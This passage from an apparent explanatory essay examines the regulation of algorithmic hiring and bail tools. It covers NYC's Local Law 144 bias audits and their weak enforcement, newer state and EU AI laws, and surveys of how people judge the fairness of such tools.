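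The worry about racial balancing is more substantial. According to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*, the Justice Department accused the EEOC of pushing employers to consider race in hiring and promotions. An employer with a good test may find it cheaper to adjust the results than to prove in court that the test is necessary. But adjusting them by race can be illegal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because white firefighters did better on it. The strength of this objection depends partly on how much it costs to validate a test and how often employers respond to the threat of a lawsuit by using quotas. Making good tests easier to defend would reduce the pressure to adjust results without protecting bad tests.

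Civil rights advocates, however, fear the opinion will make it harder for Black workers and other marginalized groups to prove discrimination (Hill, 2026, *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional*). Applicants rarely see how a company chose its criteria, so they may have little evidence except the results.

Some states are strengthening protection against disparate impact as federal protection weakens. New York and New Jersey recently wrote it into law, Law360 reported. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that, since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims. Lin's June ruling also lets people outside California bring claims under California law over software run from the state, which could partly make up for weaker federal protection.

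### A right to see and correct the record

In Kistler v. Eightfold AI, another California case, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold collected personal information about applicants from unverified sources and used it to rank them by their "likelihood of success" without their knowledge or consent, according to HR Dive. They want applicants to be able to see the reports about them and correct mistakes. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law from 1970, gives people similar rights when an employer buys a background report. The employer must get permission first and give the person a copy before rejecting them because of it, and the person can dispute errors. A central question in the case is whether an applicant score counts as that kind of report.

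Suppose hiring software omits a job from one in ten résumés, equally often for every group. The impact ratio could be 1, in which case a disparate impact claim would fail, but an applicant who saw the record could correct the error. If the software instead reads every résumé correctly but gives too much weight to unpaid internships, the applicant has nothing to correct, and any disparity remains. Loomis had the same problem with COMPAS, because correcting the information about him would not change how the software weighted it.

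People can support the right to correct a record whatever they think about disparate impact, because employers and rejected applicants both lose when software gets someone's work history wrong. But applicants have to use the right themselves, and someone who applies for 100 jobs may not have time to check 100 reports. A correction may also come after the employer has filled the job.

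## New York City's hiring audits and the laws that followed

In July 2023, New York City became the first place to make employers test commercial hiring software for bias and publish the results. Employers there are supposed to post some figures online showing how the software treats different groups, the kind of information the plaintiffs in Mobley v. Workday have had to sue for. But the law sets no minimum score, so an employer can publish a very unequal result and keep using the tool.

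### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that gives job applicants, or employees up for promotion, a score, classification or recommendation. A computer must have helped choose the inputs and their weights, so a points system that a manager devised by hand is exempt. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

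An auditor with no financial interest in the employer or the vendor must test the tool every year. The auditor calculates impact ratios for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and each of the 14 combinations of the two. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability, so an audit would not have helped Mobley with his age and disability claims. The employer must post the ratios, the number of applicants, and the selection rates on its website.

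Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A notice on the careers page is enough. Applicants may ask for a different kind of assessment, but this law doesn't oblige the employer to offer one. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

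In one example from the city's rules, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median. That gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. The law requires the employer to publish that figure but not to change the tool.

### The four-fifths guideline

Suppose an employer's software selects 60 of 200 men for interviews (30%) and 45 of 200 women (22.5%). The impact ratio for women is

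22.5% / 30% = 0.75

That is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold in the 1978 federal guideline. The EEOC has called the guideline "merely a rule of thumb", and a ratio above or below 0.8 doesn't settle a case.

The employer in the example would reach 0.8 by selecting 48 women instead of 45, and a difference of three interviews hardly seems enough to separate a fair employer from an unfair one. Someone who thinks any needless barrier is wrong could object to a ratio of 0.95, while someone who cares only about merit could accept 0.5 if the software picked the best workers. The disparity also looks smaller when measured by rejections instead of selections. The software rejected 70% of the men and 77.5% of the women, a ratio of 0.90 rather than 0.75.

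The number of applicants matters too. If the software treated men and women alike, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time with 200 applicants of each sex, but less than once in a million times with 2,000 of each and the same selection rates. With 20 of each, selecting six men and four women gives a ratio of 0.67, and selecting one more woman raises it to 0.83.

Very small groups make the problem worse, because the rules compare every group with the one that did best. If a tool gave random scores to 14 groups of 12 people, typically about nine people in the luckiest group and three in the unluckiest would score above the median, a ratio of about 0.33. The 12 Asian women in the city's example have the same ratio, so their result could easily be due to chance. Auditors may leave out the ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This removes some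 of the least reliable ratios, but the published summary must still give each of those groups' number of applicants and selection or scoring rate.

### Choosing the applicants to count

An auditor also has to decide which applicants to count. Suppose the job in the example requires a license, which all 200 men have but 50 of the women lack. If the auditor counts only people with a license, the software selected 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the ratio rises from 0.75 to 1. The ratio of 1 is better for judging the software. But if the job doesn't really need a license, the ratio of 0.75 better reflects how the whole hiring process treats women.

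Employers that use the same tool may also combine their data. If a second employer selects 400 of 800 men and 400 of 800 women, the combined rates are 46% and 44.5%, and the ratio is 0.97. Both employers can publish that figure, even though the first employer's own ratio is 0.75. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the law also lets auditors leave out certain data, such as particular time periods, if they disclose the choice.

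For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women score above the median, so the published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, and 30 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33, which an applicant could not learn from the audit.

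### Employers that publish nothing

In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues report in *Null Compliance* (2024) that the students found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Even among the 267 employers with job openings in New York, only 14 had posted an audit.

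The study can't show how many employers were breaking the law. The share of covered employers that had posted an audit could be anywhere from under 5%, if all of the other 373 employers used a tool that the law covers, to 100%, if none of them did. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. An employer may not use such software, may not know about the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may also be waiting for an auditor, hiding a bad result, or sending notices only by email. Some employers may have posted an audit where the students didn't find it.

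Employers have a lot of room to decide that a tool is exempt. Suppose two companies use the same software. One weights the software's score at 40%, and experience and references at 30% each. The other weights the score and experience at 35% each, and references at 30%. Only the first company needs an audit, because its score counts more than any other factor, although a low score could easily keep an applicant from being hired at either one. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that companies essentially make this decision themselves. Of the 26 employers that answered a survey for the Cornell study, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

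Employers also have a reason not to publish audit results when the law does apply. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue them for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost much more than the city's fines, which Wright and colleagues put at a maximum of $547,500 a year. Auditors interviewed for a related study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. In the Workday case, a judge let the company keep its own bias tests confidential.

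Wright and colleagues want the law to cover any tool that produces a score or ranking of applicants, however the employer uses it. That would make missing audits easier to interpret, though some employers would have to audit scores that hardly affect their decisions. Wright and colleagues also want employers to send their audits to a single public collection, so that applicants wouldn't have to search for them.

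Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some New York employers to avoid AI hiring tools even though the city wasn't enforcing it. One company told the Cornell researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether this helps applicants depends on how recruiters treat them, and the law doesn't require an audit of recruiters.

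### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. They found 116, from 31 organizations, and 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the Cornell study, only nine of 386 ratios, or 2.3%, were below 0.8. The two results are closer than they look, because the first is a share of audits and the second is a share of ratios. A full audit contains 23 ratios, so if 2.3% of ratios were low and they were spread at random, about 42% of full audits would include at least one. Neither result shows how the unpublished audits turned out.

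Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the law lets auditors leave those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. In the earlier example, suppose there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex. If they were all women, the women's selection rate would be somewhere between

45 / (200 + 50) = 18%

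if the software selected none of them, and

(45 + 50) / (200 + 50) = 38%

if it selected them all. The women's ratio could then be as low as 0.60, or women could do so much better than men that the men's ratio would be 0.79.

By this method, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed how much data was missing could really have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing people are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which still leaves a lot of doubt about audits that seem to show a fair tool.

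The rules allow audits to use "test data" instead of real applicants' records when an employer doesn't have enough of them, and 16% of the published reports did. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so any differences between groups in that audit were due to chance and not to the tool. Over half of the audits also had calculation problems, reporting a ratio above 1, which should be impossible when each group is compared with the most selected group.

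### How the city has enforced it

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, relies mainly on complaints. To complain, an applicant has to suspect that an employer used a covered tool, which is hard if the employer posts nothing.

The New York State Comptroller's office audited the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. In its December 2025 report, the office called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When state auditors called the city's 311 hotline to test the complaint system, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

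The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving matters such as the quality of the audits and the independence of the people who conducted them. These companies had all published audits, so the review doesn't show how many others should have published one and didn't.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm conducts many of these bias audits, report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to find out why complaints were so rare, so its lack of evidence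 is a weak reason to think that violations are not widespread.

This may change under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official. In October 2026, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, as well as a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. Many of the department's other priorities are consumer issues, such as subscriptions and hidden fees, so it isn't clear how much of the new capacity will go to overseeing hiring tools.

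### Disclosure, process or result

Other governments define an acceptable system in different ways. Some mainly require disclosure and leave the public to judge the system. Others require a process, such as testing the system and keeping a person in charge of it, or prohibit a result, such as discrimination against a protected group. The table sorts the laws by their main type of requirement, although most combine more than one.

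| Law | Main demand | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Disclosure | In force since July 2023 |
| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Process | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado's 2026 replacement | Disclosure | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |
| California's employment regulations | Result | In force since October 2025 |
| Illinois's amendment to its Human Rights Act | Result | In force since January 2026 |
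| EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Process | Delayed until December 2, 2027 |

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk AI systems and take steps to prevent discrimination. The state postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, and the law drew a federal legal challenge and heavy criticism from industry, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which focuses on disclosure. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), and the required impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Discrimination that was already illegal in Colorado remains illegal.

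Colorado's new law requires transparency and documentation, and gives people certain rights, when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about them. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says that companies will have to make disclosures about adverse outcomes, including decisions that materially reduce a person's access to an opportunity, and that the law will start on time only if the state's attorney general finishes the necessary rules. A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). "Materially influence" sounds broader than New York's test, since a score can influence a decision without being the most important factor. But if employers decide for themselves what counts as material, missing disclosures could be as hard to interpret as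 New York's missing audits.

California and Illinois focus on discrimination itself. California's regulations apply the state's existing employment discrimination law to automated systems. They don't require employers to test for bias, but courts may consider whether an employer tested and how it responded to the results. Employers must also keep the relevant records for four years, which could help an applicant prove a case. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (July 2026) described the rules for the state's employers as increasingly complex.

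Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Employers may not use zip codes as a proxy for such a group, much as Pennsylvania left counties out of its sentencing score. They must also tell people when they use AI for these decisions. Neither state defines discrimination by a fixed impact ratio.

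The EU AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems, including software for recruiting and evaluating job applicants and some tools that authorities use to assess whether a person will reoffend. Developers will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers and authorities that use the systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them. A prison tool such as RisCanvi could fall under these rules, but it isn't clear that a simple weighted sum counts as AI. The Act already prohibits predicting that someone will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality.

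The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. An amending regulation that postponed them took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules for hiring and criminal justice will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, said the delay would give companies more legal certainty. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the Act's basic approach hasn't changed.

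The employer with the ratio of 0.75 would face different consequences under each of these laws. In New York City, it would have to publish the ratio but could keep using the software. Under Colorado's new law, it would have to tell rejected applicants about the software's role. In California or Illinois, a rejected woman could use the disparity as evidence of discrimination. Under the EU's rules, the employer would have to use the system properly and keep people in charge of it, but no particular ratio would make the system unacceptable.

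Laws that require disclosure avoid imposing one view of fairness on everyone, but they help applicants only if applicants can find the information, understand it and apply somewhere else. Laws that require companies to follow a process can catch careless mistakes, but a company can follow every step and still end up with a tool that many people think is unfair. Laws that ban discriminatory results protect applicants the most, but someone still has to decide which disparities are justified, and in California and Illinois that will often be a court, years after the employer rejected the applicant.

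Wright and colleagues suggest that an improved law could set a minimum impact ratio, even if the number were arbitrary. A minimum would be easier to enforce, and employers would know in advance what they had to achieve. But small employers would often fall below a minimum of 0.8 by chance, and others might be tempted to adjust scores by race or sex. The ratio also doesn't measure how well the software identifies good workers. Software that picked people at random would pass with enough applicants, while software that was much better at finding good workers might fail.

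## Asking people which decisions are fair

So far, judges, commissions, employers and software companies have usually decided what counts as a fair decision. Some researchers have proposed asking the public instead. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause argue in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019) that the right measure of fairness for a given use is the one that matches people's idea of fairness. Surveys have found wide agreement on a few points, but answers on the most disputed ones vary with the wording of the questions and who takes part.

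### Which facts a court may use

*Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2017 survey of 576 people in the US about ten kinds of information on the COMPAS questionnaire. Participants read that judges in Broward County used a program that considered, for example, a defendant's school grades. They then rated how fair it was to use that information in deciding on bail. The table gives the answers of 196 workers on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. The other 380 participants, who were more representative of the US population, ranked the ten kinds similarly but agreed with one another less.

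| Information about the defendant | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Attitudes toward crime | 40% | 51% |
| Neighborhood safety | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
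| Education and behavior at school | 21% | 71% |

The company that makes COMPAS says its risk score doesn't use most of these items, so participants were partly judging a tool different from the real one. Their answers still show what they would object to.

To find out why people disagreed, the researchers had them rate each kind of information on eight properties, including whether it was relevant to the decision, whether it was reliable, whether it was private, whether a person could choose to change it, and whether it could cause someone to break the terms of bail. A single formula used a person's eight ratings to predict whether that person would call the information fair to use. It was right 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk workers, while always guessing "fair" would have been right 57% of the time. People disagreed most about the properties that involve causes. Grgić-Hlača and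 colleagues conclude that people mostly share moral reasoning but differ about the facts, and that better data might settle those differences.

That may be too hopeful. Relevance had by far the largest effect in the formula, and whether something is relevant to a bail decision is only partly a question of fact. Someone who thinks bail should depend only on a person's own conduct will call a friend's arrest irrelevant even if it predicts crime. Two people could therefore give different relevance ratings because they disagree morally, and that disagreement would appear in the formula as a factual one.

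A later survey, *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025), found that 91.5% of participants would let a tool for predicting reoffending use criminal history, but only 35.5% would allow age, 17.5% sex and 6% race. Pennsylvania's sentencing score uses both age and sex, so most of these people would presumably reject it. They might feel differently if they knew how leaving out sex changes women's scores. An earlier study by Grgić-Hlača and co-authors found that about a fifth of people thought it fair to consider race, but 42% thought so if it made predictions more accurate.

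### Which measure people choose

Srivastava and colleagues tested which of four measures of fairness best fitted each person's judgments. They asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers about crime prediction and another 100 about skin cancer prediction. Each participant saw up to 20 pairs of algorithms and chose the more discriminatory one in each pair. For each pair, a picture showed ten people's race and sex, each algorithm's predictions about them, and the actual outcomes. The researchers picked each new pair based on the participant's earlier answers, to narrow down the best-fitting measure.

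The researchers had expected most people to care about error rates when the subject was crime. Instead, 80% of participants gave answers that matched the simplest measure, equal selection rates, under which an algorithm predicts reoffending for the same share of every group. Only 4% matched equal false negative rates, and 2% matched predictive parity, the measure Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. When the subject was skin cancer, 73% matched equal selection rates.

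By that measure, even a perfect forecast is unfair whenever the groups have different base rates. One participant seems to have noticed this and asked, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?" People may have favored equal selection rates partly because they are easy to see in a picture of ten people, whereas comparing error rates requires separate counts of those who did and didn't reoffend. To test this, the researchers showed all the rates to 20 people judging crime predictions and 20 judging cancer predictions. The choices of 17 people in the crime group still matched equal selection rates, compared with nine in the cancer group.

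Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness*, got a different result by making people choose between imperfect models. They showed 502 Mechanical Turk workers bar charts of two models for granting bail, each of which was equal between Black and white defendants in one respect and unequal in another. About 55% preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, while 16% preferred equal accuracy. When the unequal rates put white defendants at a disadvantage, 47% preferred equal false positive rates to equal chances of getting bail, while 16% preferred equal chances of getting bail. There was no clear preference between these two when the unequal rates put Black defendants at a disadvantage.

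The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the main experiment by Srivastava and colleagues didn't include equal false positive rates among its four measures. In the other study, the model with equal false positive rates was correct for 79% of one racial group and 53% of the other, an average of 66%, while the model with equal accuracy was correct for 61% of each. Some participants may have preferred the first model only because it was correct more often on average.

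In eight of the 12 versions of Harrison and colleagues' experiment, a clear majority of participants preferred a human judge to either model, often because a judge can consider each case individually. And 39% of participants called at least one model unbiased, or only somewhat biased, but still not very fair. One explained that wrongly denying bail to 35% of both races was a high error rate, a complaint that equalizing rates between groups wouldn't address.

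People's judgments of fairness also depend on what they know about the groups. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, recruited largely through a computer science department and data science groups, to rate software that detects cancer. Participants favored equal accuracy for two races when they had no information about how well separate models worked for each race, or when those models worked equally well. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to think it fairer for the final system to keep the difference. In one question, that meant favoring 88% accuracy for one race and 78% for the other over 88% for both, perhaps because people doubted that 88% for both was possible.

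The stakes also affect people's answers. Srivastava and colleagues had people choose between algorithms, such as one that was right for 89% of women and 99% of men and another that was right for 86% of each. The second is less accurate for both sexes, so anyone who picks it must value equality even when nobody benefits. People gave more weight to accuracy when a prediction would determine jail time than when it would set the bail amount.

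### Politics, race and experience

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people in the US, one on software that recommends job applicants for interviews and one on software that recommends defendants for release. Some participants read that the software treated people equally whatever their group. Others read that, among people with similar records, it favored either groups that had historically faced discrimination or historically privileged groups.

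People of all races and political views liked the equal software and disliked the software that favored the privileged. They disagreed about software that helped groups that had faced discrimination. In hiring, liberals rated it about as highly as the equal software, while conservatives rated it as poorly as the software that favored the privileged. For bail, the clearer split was by race, with white participants more critical of it than others. These divisions were small compared with the agreement. Which software people read about explained roughly a fifth of the variation in fairness ratings, while the splits by politics or race explained 2% to 3%.

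Nearly everyone wants similar people to be treated equally, but they can also disagree about who counts as similar. The COMPAS dispute was partly about whether similar defendants are those with the same estimated risk or those who would actually behave the same way. Someone on either side could have given the highest rating to the software that treated similar people equally, so agreement on that rating is less useful than it looks.

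The disagreement seems to come partly from different beliefs about who has been treated badly. Liberals named more groups as marginalized, and in the bail study white participants were less likely than others to name racial minorities. Some participants read two paragraphs about past discrimination before they saw the software, but this made no measurable difference to their ratings.

Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that political views and personal experience also affect which facts people think a bail tool may fairly use. Srivastava and colleagues saw little political difference in their experiment on crime, where the answers of 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives matched equal selection rates. But fewer than a fifth of the participants were conservative, so the researchers could easily have missed a political difference.

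Most of this research comes from the US. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reviewed 39 studies, 23 of which were conducted only there. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) drew mainly on people in Denmark who had dealt with one recruitment agency. It matched the views of different groups to different sets of fairness measures, which the researchers plan to use to audit the agency's software and its recruiters. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) grouped people by the measures they preferred for a job-matching system and found five clusters. Only one cluster tended to prioritize disparate impact, a measure close to the equal selection rates that most of Srivastava and colleagues' participants favored.

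### What a survey can establish

Surveys can show whether people will accept a system, and whether officials who claim public support for it are right. They can also reveal objections that experts have missed, such as the widespread dislike of judging defendants by their friends. To conclude from surveys what is fair, researchers must also assume that people are good judges of fairness. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) criticizes this research for making that assumption implicitly and testing mathematical definitions of fairness against people's answers.

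US criminal law treats convicting an innocent person as much worse than acquitting a guilty one. *Error Aversions and Due Process* reports surveys of more than 12,000 people in which majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents said the two errors were equally bad. A sizable minority thought false acquittals were worse. In one experiment where everyone saw the same evidence, people who most wanted to avoid false acquittals voted to convict 58% of the time, compared with 25% for those who most wanted to avoid false convictions.

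Few people would conclude that courts should lower the standard of proof to match public opinion. Rights at trial exist partly to protect defendants whom most people would be willing to convict. The same reasoning applies to bail, because if a majority set the rule, most of them would not be the people jailed under it.

Even if every answer were sensible, combining them could produce a rule that few people support. Suppose a court built a tool from whatever information a majority of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' Mechanical Turk workers considered fair. It would use current charges, criminal history, substance abuse, and stability of work and housing. The share who thought all four were fair could be as low as

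95% + 94% + 68% + 62% − 300% = 19%

because the people who objected to each one may have been different people. Averaging has a similar problem. If half the public would accept no needless detentions to prevent a crime and the other half would accept ten, the average is five, which everyone rejects.

In nine of the 12 versions of their experiment, Harrison and colleagues found no clear preference between the two models, and at least 24% of participants favored each one. They therefore warn developers against settling such choices by public vote, since a narrow majority would leave many people unhappy and a choice between two models leaves out the option of using neither.

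### How many needless detentions?

One way to compare methods of setting a standard is to use each to decide how many needless detentions preventing one crime justifies. Call this number k. Under the usual rule for setting a threshold, a court should detain someone only if the probability of a crime is at least 1/(1 + k), which is 50% if k is 1 and 20% if k is 4.

Stevenson and Mayson cite a study of COMPAS in which even the highest-risk defendants had a 2.5% chance of being rearrested for a violent offense within a month. Preventing one such offense would mean jailing about 40 people for a month, 39 of them needlessly. They also ask whether to jail ten people for 30 days each to stop one armed robbery. The median respondent in their survey thought three days in jail was as bad as being robbed. If every day in jail is equally bad, those 300 days do as much harm as 100 robberies. An armed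 robbery may be worse than the robbery respondents had in mind, but probably not 100 times worse.

People who consider the two errors at a trial equally bad might set k at 1, which is far more permissive than Stevenson and Mayson's survey suggests. The surveys differ in perspective as well as subject. Stevenson and Mayson asked people to imagine being in jail themselves, while the trial surveys asked about errors that would mostly happen to somebody else. The host of University of Virginia School of Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7* praised Stevenson and Mayson's approach for making people count the harm of jail as their own. Which wording is better depends on whether people should judge the rule as possible detainees or as members of the public, and a survey can't settle that.

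**A legislature could set k openly.** US constitutional law allows detention before trial when public safety outweighs a person's liberty, but it doesn't specify how to weigh them. A statute could permit at most two needless detentions for each violent crime prevented, which would set the threshold for detention at a one-in-three risk. This would replace the varying risk levels that counties such as Dane County choose for themselves, and voters could see the number and demand a different one. If the COMPAS figures are typical, a one-in-three threshold would also rule out nearly all detention based on such scores. The main danger is that legislators, answering to voters who don't expect to be arrested, would choose a much higher number for k.

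**Officials could be required to give reasons that everyone can accept.** Reuben Binns starts from the problem that reasonable people disagree about algorithmic decisions but must live under the same rules. He looks for an answer in public reason, the idea that those in power should justify their rules with reasons that people with different values could accept. An official could cite the injuries of crime victims or the jobs that detainees lose, but not a religious doctrine about punishment. The official also could not defend a high k by saying that a month in jail matters less when the detainee is poor.

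This would exclude some answers without choosing among the rest. An official who favored a k of 1 and one who favored a k of 5 could both appeal to safety and liberty. They might also disagree about whether an accused person's suffering should count in full, as Stevenson and Mayson think the law requires.

**The people affected could deliberate.** Harrison and colleagues want data scientists to make their choices visible so that experts and the public can discuss whether to use a model at all. For bail, a panel might include crime victims, people who have been in jail, and their families. They might agree more than expected about how bad jail is, since Stevenson and Mayson found similar results for people with and without experience of jail or crime. A panel could also ask questions that a survey leaves out, such as whether text message reminders or supervision would make some detentions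 unnecessary. But its answer would depend on its members. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) recommend that oversight bodies be diverse in several ways, including politics and experience, but someone would still have to decide how many seats each group gets. There is also some reason to doubt that discussion would persuade people, since Lima and colleagues' two paragraphs didn't change anyone's mind, though reading a short text is very different from days of discussion.

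**The person judged could have a right to contest the decision.** Research by Mireia Yurrita and colleagues on human intervention in automated decisions, including an experiment with 223 people, found that the decision maker's profile affected how able and honest that person seemed, and therefore how fair the process seemed. A hearing could also make detention more accurate. Suppose a court has flagged 40 people, one of whom would commit a violent crime, and hearings lead it to release 20 of the harmless ones. To prevent the crime, the court then needlessly detains 19 people instead of 39. A defendant can correct his record or explain a missed court date, but even a harmless one can't prove what he would have done if released. The judge therefore still needs a value for k to decide whether the remaining risk is high enough to keep him in jail.
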